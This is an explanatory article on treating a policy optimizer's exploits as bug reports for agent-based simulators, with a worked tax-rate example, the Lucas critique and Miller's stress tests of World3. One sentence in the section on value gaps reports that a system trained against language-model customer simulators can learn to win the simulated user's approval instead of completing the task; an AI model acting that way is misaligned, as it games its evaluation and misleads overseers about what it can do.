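# Using policy optimizers to find and repair errors in simulated agents

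## How a policy optimizer exposes errors in simulated agents

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many simulated people, firms or traders, called agents, each respond to their own situation and together produce the behaviour of the whole population. Epidemiologists use these simulations to study how diseases spread, and economists use them to study markets. The agent model is the part of the simulator that determines how each agent responds. A policy optimizer, or planner, is an algorithm that searches for the policy with the best score in the simulator. If the agent model contains a mistake, the winning policy often scores well only because of that mistake. Such a policy, called an exploit, is useless as advice to a government, but it points to a particular fault in the agent model, which the modeler can try to repair before running the search again.

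Income tax is a convenient setting because a government can try thousands of tax codes on simulated citizens but not on real ones. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built such a simulator in *The AI Economist*. Its earners move around a two-dimensional world, collect resources, trade and build houses over ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, a planner sets the tax rate for every income bracket, and the simulator shares the revenue equally among the earners. The planner's score is a measure of social welfare, such as productivity multiplied by equality. The planner and earners both learn through reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring the most reward. A simpler simulator might give the earners a fixed rule, such as cutting their hours by a set amount whenever the tax rate rises. More recent simulators use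 large language models as the earners. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labor, describes one that pairs workers calibrated to census data with a tax-setting planner, and cautions that simulated behaviour can reflect the quirks of the language model rather than those of the population.

### Why search finds the errors

Suppose the simulator's score for each tax schedule is the true value plus some error, and that scores are too low as often as they are too high. The planner picks the schedule with the highest score. A schedule can score highest because it is good or because the simulator overrates it, so the winner's score is too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally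 distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten such options the average would be about 1.5, and with a thousand about 3.2. Similar tax schedules share most of their errors, so the overestimate grows more slowly in a real search, but a wider search still gives the planner more chances to find a schedule that the simulator overrates.

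Roboticists met the same problem when they trained controllers in imperfect physics simulators. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, considered a policy's average score over *n* randomly drawn versions of a simulator. Write that average as Ĵₙ(θ) for a policy θ, and the policy's true expected score as J(θ). Then

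E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ).

On the left, the optimizer chooses its policy after the random errors are drawn, so it can exploit them, while on the right there are no errors to exploit. Muratore and colleagues call the difference the simulation optimization bias and show that the expected best simulated score falls as *n* grows. This remedy assumes that the real system resembles the sampled versions. If every version of a tax simulator leaves out tax evasion, averaging over more of them will not correct the omission.

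Omissions of that sort are systematic errors, and the usual way of fitting a model does little to remove them. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that modelers normally minimize the average prediction error over the situations in their data. A model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial point that a policy can return to repeatedly. For example, few people in a country's tax records have faced a rate of 80%, so a bad prediction at that rate barely affects the fit, but a planner can impose that rate on everyone. Small errors also accumulate, so a simulator with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps.

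The value gap measures the damage. For a policy π it is

V_sim(π) − V_real(π),

the policy's score in the simulator minus its score in the real system. (Dann and colleagues work with the absolute size of this difference.) An optimistic error makes a policy look better than it is and pushes the gap above zero. A pessimistic error makes the policy look worse.

Language models that simulate customers provide a current example of optimistic error. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), one such simulator gave 4.8 order numbers, names and similar identifiers per turn, while real people gave 2.6. A customer-service system could look more competent with these simulated customers than it is, because it seldom has to work out what a vague request means. Training can make this worse, because simulated users sometimes agree with a system's mistakes. *From Static Context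 to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes how a system in training can then learn to get the simulated user's approval instead of completing the task.

Planners are much better at finding optimistic errors than pessimistic ones. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates this with two mazes. In the first, a barrier closed the short path to the goal after 1,000 steps. The learning agent's model still contained the path, so the agent tried it, found it blocked, corrected the model and eventually found a longer route. In the second, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the old route stayed open. Two of the three agents never used the shortcut. Their models didn't contain it, and more planning made them less likely to discover it. The third agent found it because it received a bonus for retrying actions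 it had long neglected.

When the agent in the maze acts on its plan, it runs into the barrier, which reveals the error. Nobody levies the tax that the planner chooses in a tax simulation just to see what happens, so a policy that exploits an error in the simulation stays at the top of the list with an excellent score until a person notices that something is wrong.

### The Lucas critique

Better historical data would not fix every error, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Lucas raised this objection to economic models in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and it is now called the Lucas critique. The models had the form y₍ₜ₊₁₎ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ), where y is the state of the economy, x is policy and other outside influences, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of fixed parameters that summarize how people behave. Lucas argued that θ is not fixed. People decide how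 much to save or invest partly by what they expect the government to do, so θ varies with the policy rule. One of his examples was a tax credit for firms that invest. Existing estimates assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent, but firms that know a credit is temporary have a reason to invest before it ends. In Lucas's rough calculation, a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one raises the desired stock of capital about 4.5 times as much as the older assumption implies. A model with this error can forecast well for years, because the error appears only when the policy rule changes.

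For a government that wants to stimulate investment, the error in Lucas's example is pessimistic. The model underestimates the effect of temporary credits, so a planner would pass over them and nobody would discover the error. Other errors of this kind are optimistic. In either case, planning requires a lot of the model, because the planner is meant to propose policies that nobody has tried.

Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the simulated earners learn new behavior as the taxes change. Some of them did learn to game the tax system, which earners with a fixed rule could not have done. But the modeler still chooses the earners' objective and the actions available to them. Zheng and colleagues modeled only rational earners, who were rewarded for money and penalized for labor, so retraining them will not show what happens when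 real people misunderstand their tax rate or hire an accountant. The paper warns against applying its results to any real economy.

### The loop

The proposal to treat exploits as bug reports amounts to a loop of five steps.

1. Run the planner until it has found the policy with the highest simulated score.
2. Inspect that policy, and trace which simulated people produced the high score and what they did.
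3. Decide whether the policy is an exploit or a real discovery.
4. If it is an exploit, repair the agent model.
5. Run the planner again on the repaired model.

If simulated earners adjust their hours to the average tax rate of the past five years, the planner may raise the rate to 90% for a single year and then drop it again. The modeler would see that the earners hardly reacted and that the year brought in a great deal of revenue. This looks like an exploit, because real earners with any warning would postpone bonuses and sales until the following year. But that isn't certain, because an economist might defend a one-year tax on the grounds that an unexpected levy on income people have already earned cannot discourage them from earning it.

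### Telling an exploit from a discovery

A software tester can check a program against its specification, but no specification defines how people must respond to a one-year tax. Software engineers call the lack of a reliable standard of correct behaviour the oracle problem, and *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023) describes it as particularly acute in simulation models. The tests in that study instead look for suspicious patterns in a simulator's output, such as sudden jumps, instability or growth to infinity. These patterns can reveal a fault in the code, but the revenue from the one-year tax might show none of them. *SABCEMM* (2018), which presents a simulator for agent-based market models, notes that people can confuse bugs with features of the simulation in large and complex problems. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán,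 Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) classifies the faults that arise during the development of such models and proposes activities for avoiding them. Such activities reduce the number of plain mistakes, but a policy that depends on a deliberate simplification of human behaviour still requires judgement.

The AI Economist shows how the difficulty grows as the simulator becomes more complex. Zheng and colleagues first tested their planner in a one-step economy, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the optimal tax. They could therefore check the planner's schedule against the formula's, and the two closely matched. In the larger world of trading and building, the planner produced different kinds of schedule, and in one layout with four earners it achieved 8% more social welfare than the Saez tax. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the formula misses interactions between earners,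 but the planner may instead have found a peculiarity of a toy economy with four people. The 8% gain is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because it was measured in the simulator whose accuracy is in question.

Evidence has to come from outside the simulator. One source is new data. For example, records from a country that once levied a similar tax may show whether earners postponed their income. No such records exist for a policy that has never been tried. Lucas thought the novelty of the 1962 American investment credit made its effects difficult and perhaps impossible to assess accurately, because doing so would require inferring what rule firms believed the government was following.

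Consulting a domain expert is quicker. A tax accountant could say within minutes how clients would respond to a one-year rate of 90%. But experts may reject whatever looks strange, and a planner that can only confirm what they already believe is of little use. An experiment, such as a local pilot or a laboratory session in which paid volunteers take the earners' place, gives the most direct answer because it measures real responses to the disputed policy. But volunteers who play for small sums may not behave as they would with a year's salary at stake, and Zheng and colleagues note that experiments on real economies are rare and raise ethical questions. Asking a second set of simulated people is no substitute for an experiment. *Position* treats simulation with language models as a complement to existing methods, useful for generating and stress-testing hypotheses.

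### Refit and structural repair

Once the modeler has decided that a policy is an exploit, they can repair the agent model in two ways. A refit changes only the values of the model's parameters. In the example, the modeler could have the earners respond to the last two years' tax rates instead of the last five. A structural repair adds a behaviour or mechanism that the model lacked, such as the ability to move income from one year to the next.

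A refit is quicker and easier to automate, but it can only choose among the models that the existing parameters allow. If none of those models matches the real system, the model class is misspecified. Simulated earners with a shorter memory would react sooner to the one-year tax, but they would do so by working less, whereas real earners would work as before and delay their pay. The refit may remove the exploit but worsen the simulator's predictions for ordinary tax changes. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Dann and colleagues point out that in a misspecified class, this method can lose accuracy where policies depend on it in order to fit irrelevant variation elsewhere.

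### Convergence, overfitting and effort

How useful the loop is depends on three questions. The most basic is whether it converges, meaning that the value gap of the winning policy shrinks towards zero over successive rounds, or whether each repair just leads to another exploit. Testing this requires training a new optimizer against the repaired model, because replaying the old exploit can't show whether there are new ones.

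Even if the loop converges, the simulated people may be accurate only in the situations this planner brings about. This overfitting to the planner is hard to detect when the errors are pessimistic, because the planner avoids the policies that would reveal them. One safeguard is exploration data, which are observations of the real system under policies other than those the planner currently favors.

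Building simulated agents also takes effort from the modeler. According to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), classical agent-based models require modelers to anticipate the relevant factors in people's decisions and encode each one explicitly. Language models already have some knowledge of human behaviour, but the same paper observes that most simulations built on them are not calibrated against observational data. A planner can narrow the work to the omissions that change which policy scores best. Someone still has to recognize each omission, find out what real people do, and write that behaviour into the model.

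## A worked example with a tax planner and simulated taxpayers

The loop is easiest to follow in a constructed example, with made-up taxpayers whose behaviour follows a simple formula. A government taxes all income at a single rate *t*, and a planner looks for the rate that brings in the most revenue. Without any tax, people would report a total income of 1. The simulated taxpayers report

(1 − t)ᵉ,

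where *e*, the elasticity, measures how strongly reported income responds to the share that people keep. Revenue is the rate times the reported income, t(1 − t)ᵉ. It peaks where 1 − t = et, so the planner always picks

t = 1/(1 + e).

Real taxpayers follow the same formula, with *e* = 0.25, at rates of 50% or less. Above 50%, they also shelter income, for instance by moving it into a company that pays less tax. This multiplies the income they report by 2 − 2t, a factor that falls from 1 at a rate of 50% to 0.4 at 80% and zero at 100%. The government has never set a rate as high as 50%, so a simulator with *e* = 0.25 fits the historical records perfectly.

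With that elasticity, the planner picks a tax rate of 1/1.25, or 80%. The simulator predicts revenue of 0.8 × 0.2^0.25 = 0.535. If the government levies the tax, it actually collects 0.4 times as much, or 0.214. Real revenue rises with the rate up to 50%, where it peaks at 0.420, and then falls.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes a similar mistake. A ruler takes one unit of a farmer's four-unit corn crop in peacetime and all four in wartime. An econometrician sees that high taxes bring in four times as much and recommends making them permanent. The farmer then eats the seed instead of planting it, and revenue drops to zero. Fudenberg and Levine point out that this kind of mistake tends to correct itself, because a government that adopts the policy sees it fail.

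### Refitting the elasticity

Suppose the government can levy each rate the planner picks and measure the result. After the first failure, the modeler refits *e* to match the latest measurement. At a rate of 80%, real taxpayers reported 0.267, and 0.2ᵉ equals 0.267 when *e* is 0.82. The planner now picks 1/1.82, or 55%. The government collects more than the simulator predicted, so the modeler lowers *e* to 0.38, and the planner raises the rate to 72%. The table shows the first five rounds and the point where the process settles. Its last column is the value gap, the predicted revenue minus the real revenue.

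| Round | Elasticity in simulator | Rate chosen | Predicted revenue | Real revenue | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.535 | 0.214 | +0.32 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 55% | 0.286 | 0.406 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 72% | 0.443 | 0.290 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 58% | 0.313 | 0.390 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 68% | 0.403 | 0.323 | +0.08 |
| Limit | 0.57 | 64% | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0 |

The swings shrink by about a quarter per round, and from the eleventh round on the rate stays within one percentage point of its final value, 64%. At that rate the simulator predicts revenue exactly, and a fresh optimizer trained against it would pick 64% again. The loop has succeeded by the convergence test, because the value gap is zero and no exploit remains.

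The 64% rate that the loop arrived at is still a poor one. A rate of 50% would raise 17% more revenue, and the rate from round 2 would raise 13% more. Even a rate of 41%, well within the government's past experience, would raise as much. A modeler who recorded the measured results and chose the best would have done better than one who waited for the loop to converge.

In round 2, the simulator underestimated the revenue from the 55% rate, so that rate was not an exploit. A modeler who made repairs only after disappointing results would have stopped there, with a wrong simulator but a fairly good tax. The modeler in this example corrected every wrong prediction and ended up with less revenue.

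### Why the loop settles on a bad rate

The refitted simulator correctly predicts what people report at a tax rate of 64%, but it underestimates this amount at lower positive rates and overestimates it at higher ones. It predicts revenue of 0.337 at 50% and 0.358 at 64%, so the planner does not choose 50%. The government therefore never measures the revenue at 50%, and the error remains.

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines such end points in general terms. A decision maker is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium when their action is the best one according to their model, and their model is the one, among those they consider, that best fits the data this action produces. Results from actions that nobody takes don't affect the fit. At the end of the tax loop, 64% is the best rate for an elasticity of 0.57, and 0.57 is the elasticity that best fits what people report at 64%.

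A related literature studies prediction models that change the behaviour they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes stable models, which best fit the data they bring about, from optimal ones, which have the lowest error once people have responded. Retraining can find a stable model, but that model is generally not optimal, and retraining does not always converge. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the standard guarantee of convergence requires that people's behaviour change only moderately when the model changes.

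The tax example shows why that condition matters. Suppose that taxpayers hid half their income as soon as the rate passed 50%, instead of hiding it gradually. The planner would choose 80%, then 59.5%, then 49.6%. At 49.6% nobody hides anything, so the refit would restore the original elasticity of 0.25, the planner would return to 80%, and the cycle would repeat forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a simpler case with a sudden jump in behaviour, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 while the best answer is 1/2.

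Airlines have met a damaging version of this problem. Many of them hold back some seats for customers who will pay full fare, and use past full-fare sales to estimate how many. But some customers who would pay full fare buy a cheap ticket if one is available. When the airline releases more cheap seats, full-fare sales fall, so it lowers its estimate of full-fare demand and releases still more cheap seats. In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) worked through a flight with 100 seats where the best policy was to hold back 95. The airline's original, mistaken model held back 70. When they repeatedly refitted the model to the flight's own sales, the number of seats held back fell to the worst possible value. The forecasting method was sound, but the model left out customers' choice between fares.

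Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, found the same pattern in a model of an overconfident team member. When the team does worse than he expects, he blames his teammates and takes more control, which lowers performance further and seems to confirm his view of them. His beliefs eventually settle where he correctly predicts the team's average output, and they would pass a statistical test that compares his prediction errors with the errors he should expect. The converged tax simulator would also pass such a test if the modeler applied it only to revenue collected at 64%.

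### Errors that the planner avoids

The first refit removed an optimistic error at 80% and introduced a pessimistic one at 50%. The planner had led the modeler to the optimistic error, but it avoided the pessimistic one, much as two of the learning agents in the maze never found the new shortcut.

The same thing happens to people who learn from experience. They stop trying things that have gone badly, so they rarely find out when their bad impression was wrong. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias can arise even when people don't avoid an option completely. In one example, an option has an average payoff of zero and a standard deviation of one. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first results were good on average, but only once more if they were bad. The final estimates average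 −0.14, and about 59% of them are negative, because learners gather less new evidence to correct a bad first impression than a good one.

Governments can also get stuck in this way. Fudenberg and Levine simplify an existing economic model in which a government chooses between high and low redistribution. Under high redistribution nobody invests, and the government values the outcome at 1.5. It believes that nobody would invest under low redistribution either, so it values that policy at only 1. But people would invest, and low redistribution would be worth 2. The government's belief is consistent with everything it observes, so it never switches policy. A government that cares enough about the future might experiment anyway, if it has only mild doubts about low redistribution. The tax planner only maximizes revenue in the current simulator, so it has no incentive to experiment.

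A small experiment can be enough. If the government lowered the rate from 64% to 60%, the converged simulator would predict a slight fall in revenue, from 0.358 to 0.357, but real revenue would rise to 0.382. This one trial would show that the simulator is wrong and that the rate should come down. The simulator gave the right level of revenue at 64% but the wrong slope, and the slope determines whether to raise or lower the rate. Esponda and Pouzo make this point with a worker who doesn't understand a progressive income tax. If she assumes that each extra dollar is taxed at her average rate, she works too much. If she instead fits a straight line to the taxes she pays, she is still wrong about the tax schedule, but she learns the correct rate on her next dollar and works the right amount.

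Process engineers have built a method on the same idea. Costello, François and Bonvin (2013) write in *Real-Time Optimization when Plant and Model have Different Sets of Inputs* that repeatedly refitting a model and optimizing it is very unlikely to reach a plant's true optimum when the model's structure is wrong. Their method leaves the model unchanged, measures the plant's real slope with small trials around the current setting, and adds a correction to the optimization problem. If the method converges, it reaches a point where the plant's real slope is zero.

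The tax example is awkward for a method based on slopes because the best rate is at a sharp corner. Reported income responds to the tax with an elasticity of 1.25 above 50%, where the planner would move to 44%, and 0.25 below 50%, where it would move back to 80%. Costello and colleagues deal with instability by damping each correction, which slows progress. If the planner started at 80% and moved a tenth of the way each round, it would fall below 50% after 18 rounds and then stay between about 49% and 53%. It would also need at least two measurements per round, one at the current rate and one nearby.

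Small trials can also mislead. In another example from Fudenberg and Levine, two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. When one country stops, all the investment moves to the other, so ending monopolies looks disastrous. If both stopped, investors would stay and both countries would be better off. A tax pilot in one region could fail for a similar reason if people can report their income elsewhere. More varied exploration data, or a planner that searches for prediction errors instead of higher revenue, could reveal errors that small trials miss.

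### Adding the missing behaviour

A structural repair starts from the same failure at 80%. Instead of changing *e*, the modeler asks where the missing income went and learns from tax advisers that people sheltered it. The modeler then adds this behaviour to the simulated taxpayers. Above some threshold *s*, the share of income that they leave unsheltered falls in a straight line from 1 to zero at a tax rate of 100%:

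(1 − t)/(1 − s).

At 80% the measured share was 0.4, which gives *s* = 0.5. The planner now picks 50%, and the government collects 0.420 in revenue, as the simulator predicts. One round of repair is enough. It uses the same single measurement as the first refit, but it also requires knowing that taxpayers shelter income and roughly how sheltering grows with the rate.

The result depends on getting that behaviour right. Suppose the modeler took the threshold from an adviser's guess without checking it against the measurement. If the guess was 60%, the planner would pick 60%, and the government would collect 0.382 instead of the predicted 0.477. That shortfall would prompt another repair. If the guess was 40%, the planner would pick 44%, and the government would collect 0.384 instead of the predicted 0.355. Officials would probably be pleased, although they could have collected 0.420. A pessimistic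 error can therefore survive a structural repair, and it is easy to overlook when the results are better than expected.

The failure at 80% may also suggest closing the shelters, a policy the planner could not choose because it could only change the tax rate. If the government could close them completely, real taxpayers would behave like the original simulated ones, and a rate of 80% would raise 0.535.

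### Checking the refit against older data

The modeler could have noticed the structural fault without consulting anyone. Each refit used only the latest measurement and ignored the historical records, which the original simulator fitted perfectly. Those records imply an elasticity of 0.25, while the measurements at tax rates of 55%, 72% and 80% imply 0.38, 0.71 and 0.82. These numbers would agree if the elasticity were a fixed feature of taxpayers, but they rise with the tax rate once it passes 50%, so the refitted simulator is open to the Lucas critique.

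Fitting all the data at once reveals the conflict. Suppose the records cover rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the modeler adds the failure at 80%. An ordinary least-squares fit to the logarithms of reported income gives an elasticity of 0.74. With this value, the simulator underestimates reported income at 40% by 22% and overestimates it at 80% by 14%. No other elasticity can remove both errors, because raising it worsens the first and lowering it worsens the second. Real records contain noise, so a modeler would have to compare these errors with the usual scatter in the data. But errors that change direction between low and high rates are a reason to look for a missing behaviour.

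Pooling the data helps only if somebody examines the misfit. If a modeler keeps adding measurements and refitting automatically, there will eventually be so many measurements from recent rounds that the historical records hardly affect the fit. The planner's rate then drifts to the same 64% as before.

### When nobody can measure the result

Without a real measurement, the modeler has to judge from experience whether the planner's choice looks plausible. Suppose an 80% rate seems absurd. The modeler concludes that the simulated taxpayers respond too weakly and raises *e*, and the planner then picks a lower rate. The modeler repeats this until the rate no longer seems surprising.

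With this procedure the modeler can get any tax rate *t* by setting the elasticity *e* to 1/*t* − 1. A modeler who finds 70% reasonable will stop at an elasticity of 0.43, where the simulator predicts revenue of 0.418 but the tax would raise only 0.311. A modeler who expects 50% will stop at an elasticity of 1 and recommend the best policy, but the simulator will predict revenue of 0.250 when the true figure is 0.420. In both cases the planner's calculation only reproduces the rate the modeler expected.

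Researchers have the same habit when they analyse data. The physicist Saul Perlmutter says in the PsyPost article *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research* that people tend to look for mistakes only when a result surprises them, so their conclusions drift towards earlier findings. To counter this, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) recommend blind analysis, in which researchers work with altered data that hide the true result until the analysis is mostly complete (Stanford News, 2015).

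A modeler could borrow part of this method by choosing each repair before seeing which tax rate it leads to. They would set the elasticity from published studies, add the sheltering that tax advisers describe, and only then run the planner. The simulator could still be wrong about untried tax rates, but the modeler could no longer adjust the elasticity to get a familiar answer from the planner.

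## World3 and the search algorithm set to break it

World3, a model of the world's economy and environment from 1900 to 2100, has more than fifty adjustable constants, whereas the tax simulator had one parameter and one missing behaviour. World3 was used for *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome on how long population and industry could keep growing on a finite planet. It is a system dynamics model, a type Jay Forrester created at MIT in the 1950s. These models have stocks, such as the number of people or the amount of industrial capital, and flows, such as births and investment, that raise or lower them. World3 has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, nonrenewable resources and pollution. More people have more children, and more capital produces more investment, so both stocks grow exponentially until hunger, pollution, eroded land or scarce resources limit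 them. *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* (Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard, 2026) describes eleven published scenarios, most of which end in overshoot and a sharp fall in human welfare during this century. The "business as usual" scenario has matched the historical record reasonably well up to 2020.

World3 models humanity as four age groups rather than as individual agents. Its agent model is a set of rules for how whole populations behave, such as how many children people have at a given income and how much of its output a society reinvests. These rules can be wrong in the same ways as rules for individual taxpayers.

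### Miller's Active Nonlinear Tests

Modelers usually check a model like this by sensitivity analysis, changing one parameter at a time and measuring how much the output changes. This can miss changes that are harmless alone but serious together. Suppose a society reinvests 30% of its output, needs three units of capital to produce one unit of output a year, and has machines that last 12.5 years, so that 8% of its capital wears out each year. Its capital grows by 2% a year and multiplies about sevenfold in a century. If the reinvestment rate, the capital needed per unit of output or the machines' lifetime worsens by 10%, the capital still grows to between 2.7 and 3.0 times its original size. If all three worsen by 10%, it shrinks by half.

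In this small example, the modeler could work out the combined effect by hand. In World3, the effect of one parameter depends on which feedback is limiting growth at the time, which in turn depends on the other parameters. The version that Costa-Alves and colleagues fitted to data has 54 constants. Raising and lowering each one separately takes 108 runs, but there are about 18 quadrillion ways to raise or lower all of them at once. At a thousand runs per second, trying every combination would take more than 500,000 years.

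In *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, Miller (1998) proposed using an optimizer to search for the damaging combinations, and demonstrated the idea on World3. The optimizer was a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on breeding. Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon (2015) described the general scheme of such algorithms in *Beyond Corroboration*. Applied to Miller's task, the scheme works as follows.

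1. Draw a population of candidates at random. Each candidate is a complete list of parameter values, all close to their calibrated settings.
2. Run the model with each list, and score the list by how far the output departs from the model's calibrated behaviour.
3. Choose pairs of parents, favouring lists with high scores.
4. Build a new list from each pair by mixing the parents' values, and then change some values at random.
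5. Run the model with the new lists, discard the weaker candidates and return to step 3.

Mixing the parents' values helps when one list has part of a damaging combination and another has the rest. In the capital example, a list with low reinvestment and a list with short-lived machines could produce a child with both.

Breaking the model is informative because the parameters are limited, whereas anybody can break a model with absurd inputs. A modeler who knows the lifetime of the world's machines only to within 10% has no grounds for preferring the standard value to one 10% lower. If the forecast changes completely between the two, the evidence behind the model does not support the forecast.

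In World3, Miller found "small, but powerful, nonlinear effects" that may point to weaknesses in the original model. He wanted modelers to use such breaks to find weak points in a model's structure and begin improving its design. The right repair depends on how realistic the break is. If the damaging values are realistic, the modeler may have to measure those parameters more accurately or give a range of forecasts. If the real world would never respond as the broken model does, the model is probably missing some stabilizing behaviour and needs a structural repair.

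An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. Miller wrote in his 1996 working paper that the method could test a model's structure and robustness, and in the published version that it could validate them. Testing is the safer claim, because a genetic algorithm can fail to find a way to break the model even when one exists.

### Parameters and policies

The tax planner chose the policy while the simulated taxpayers stayed the same. Miller's algorithm instead changed the numbers inside World3, looking for a version of the world in which the forecast failed. Its result is therefore a reason to doubt the model's forecast rather than a policy recommendation, which is what the planner's exploit calls into question.

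Each kind of search can miss what the other finds. Suppose someone had applied Miller's test to the original tax simulator, fixing the tax rate at 80% and varying the elasticity of 0.25 by up to 10% in either direction. Predicted revenue would have stayed between 0.51 and 0.56, close to the standard prediction of 0.535, so the simulator would have looked robust even though real revenue at that rate was 0.214. No elasticity in that range could account for taxpayers sheltering their income. The planner chose the 80% rate, where this missing behaviour mattered most.

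An advantage of a parameter search is that the modeler can set it to push the output up, down, or simply away from the standard run, so it can find pessimistic errors that a planner would avoid. It also requires no real-world trial of a policy. But it tests only the parameters that the modeler wrote into the model.

### Later versions of the search

Stonedahl and Wilensky (2010) applied a similar test to Artificial Anasazi, a model of farming households in an Arizona valley between about 800 and 1350 AD. Modelers can compare its simulated population with archaeologists' estimates for that period. Earlier tests had varied one parameter at a time. Stonedahl and Wilensky let a genetic algorithm vary several together, within 10% of their calibrated values, and the simulated population departed dramatically from the historical record. They also found a small coding error. Such errors are the easiest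 to act on because the modeler can compare the code with the model's description without having to judge how the Anasazi behaved.

Chérel and colleagues wanted to find more than one surprise per search. They object that a test like Miller's searches only a small region around the calibrated values, measures everything against one target, and narrows as it approaches the largest departure. Their method, Pattern Space Exploration, has no target. The modeler picks two or three measures of the model's output and divides each into intervals, forming a grid of cells. The algorithm counts how many candidates have landed in each cell. To choose a parent, it draws two candidates at random and keeps the one from the less visited cell. Parameters that produced rare output therefore have more offspring, and the search keeps spreading into new kinds of output.

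The first trial used a simulated flock of 128 birds, because physicists had already described five kinds of movement in such flocks. In some the birds keep fixed positions relative to one another, in others they swirl around inside the flock, and in one they never form a flock at all. Chérel and colleagues varied five parameters and measured the size of the largest group, how much neighbours moved relative to each other, and the birds' speed. Their method tried 100,000 sets of parameters, with 100 simulations for each. It found all five kinds of movement. It also found many combinations of the three measures that a regular grid and two other standard sampling plans missed.

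The second trial used MARIUS, a model of 1,145 cities in the former Soviet Union that reproduces how their sizes changed between 1959 and 1989. The search found both plausible and highly unrealistic futures, and Chérel and colleagues count the unrealistic ones as evidence against the model. That evidence is weaker than Miller's because the search ranges were so wide. One parameter, calibrated at 0.34, could go as high as 100, and another, calibrated at 0.26, could reach 1,000. A strange result at such extremes may show only that the modeler should have set narrower limits.

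Chérel and colleagues place the search inside a loop much like the one for planners. The modeler explores the outputs, revises the assumptions behind any that contradict the evidence, and explores the revised model, repeating these steps until the model is satisfactory. They also explain why it is hard to know when to stop. In the flocking trial, 95% of the patterns had appeared by about the 81,400th set of parameters, so new ones had become scarce. That could mean the model could produce few other patterns, or that the rest lay in regions the algorithm could hardly reach. The same doubt applies when a fresh optimizer finds no exploit in a repaired simulator.

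### An optimizer in charge of World3's capital

In 2026 Costa-Alves and colleagues used an optimizer to plan policy in World3. They first rewrote the model so that a computer could calculate how a small change in any input would affect the final score. The original program looks up many relationships in tables and draws straight lines between the entries, so the slope can jump where two lines meet. Replacing the lines with smooth curves allowed the optimizer to follow the slope towards a better policy, which takes far fewer runs than evolving one.

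They then fitted the 54 constants to 22 historical data series from 1960 to 2020, such as birth rates, life expectancy and arable land. Fourteen of the series describe population. The fitted model reproduced total population and life expectancy to within about 5 or 6%.

For the policy search, Costa-Alves and colleagues held the constants fixed and let the optimizer control how the world divides its industrial output between 2000 and 2100. Standard World3 calculates the shares for agriculture, consumption and services from the current state of the world, using rules that stand in for society's decisions. They disconnected those rules and let the optimizer choose the three shares, with the remainder going back into industry. Each share had a value at 11 points, one per decade. The first value was fixed, so the optimizer chose ten values for each share, or 30 decision variables in total. A 25-year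 delay smoothed these choices so that the shares could not change abruptly.

The optimizer used two scores. One was a welfare index that combines life expectancy, education and income and gives more weight to years with more people. The other was an ecological footprint, the land that human activity requires relative to what is available. Both scores discounted future outcomes by 2% a year, so an outcome 50 years away counted just over a third as much as the same outcome today.

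Costa-Alves and colleagues found the best policy for each score and a range of compromises between them. Across these policies, welfare varied by a factor of about 1.7 and the footprint by about a fifth. The policy with the smallest footprint achieved about two-fifths less welfare than the best policy for welfare. A middle compromise achieved about half of the possible reduction in footprint and kept more than nine-tenths of the welfare. Business as usual did worse on each score than policies that matched it on the other.

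Finding the best policy for one score took just under 30 seconds on a single processor core, and the whole sequence of fitting, optimizing and tracing the compromises took about four minutes. Repeating each single-score search from 15 different starting points produced the same best policies. This makes it less likely that the optimizer had stopped at a poor solution, but it doesn't test whether World3 scores the policies correctly.

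### Faults from calibration

Costa-Alves and colleagues found most of the faults they report while fitting the model to data, before any policy search. Industrial output per person grew more slowly in the model than in the historical data after the 2000s, because World3 has no mechanism for raising productivity. The pollution sector has a single stock of long-lived toxic chemicals, which the researchers fitted to carbon dioxide data. They could match the rise in carbon dioxide, but one stock cannot represent how carbon moves between the air and the sinks that absorb it.

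Another fault produced no visible error. World3 multiplies the death rate when pollution passes a threshold, but pollution stayed below that threshold from 1970 to 2020. The data therefore fit a mild effect and a catastrophic one equally well, and no fitting method can determine which is correct. The tax records similarly had no data for rates above 50%.

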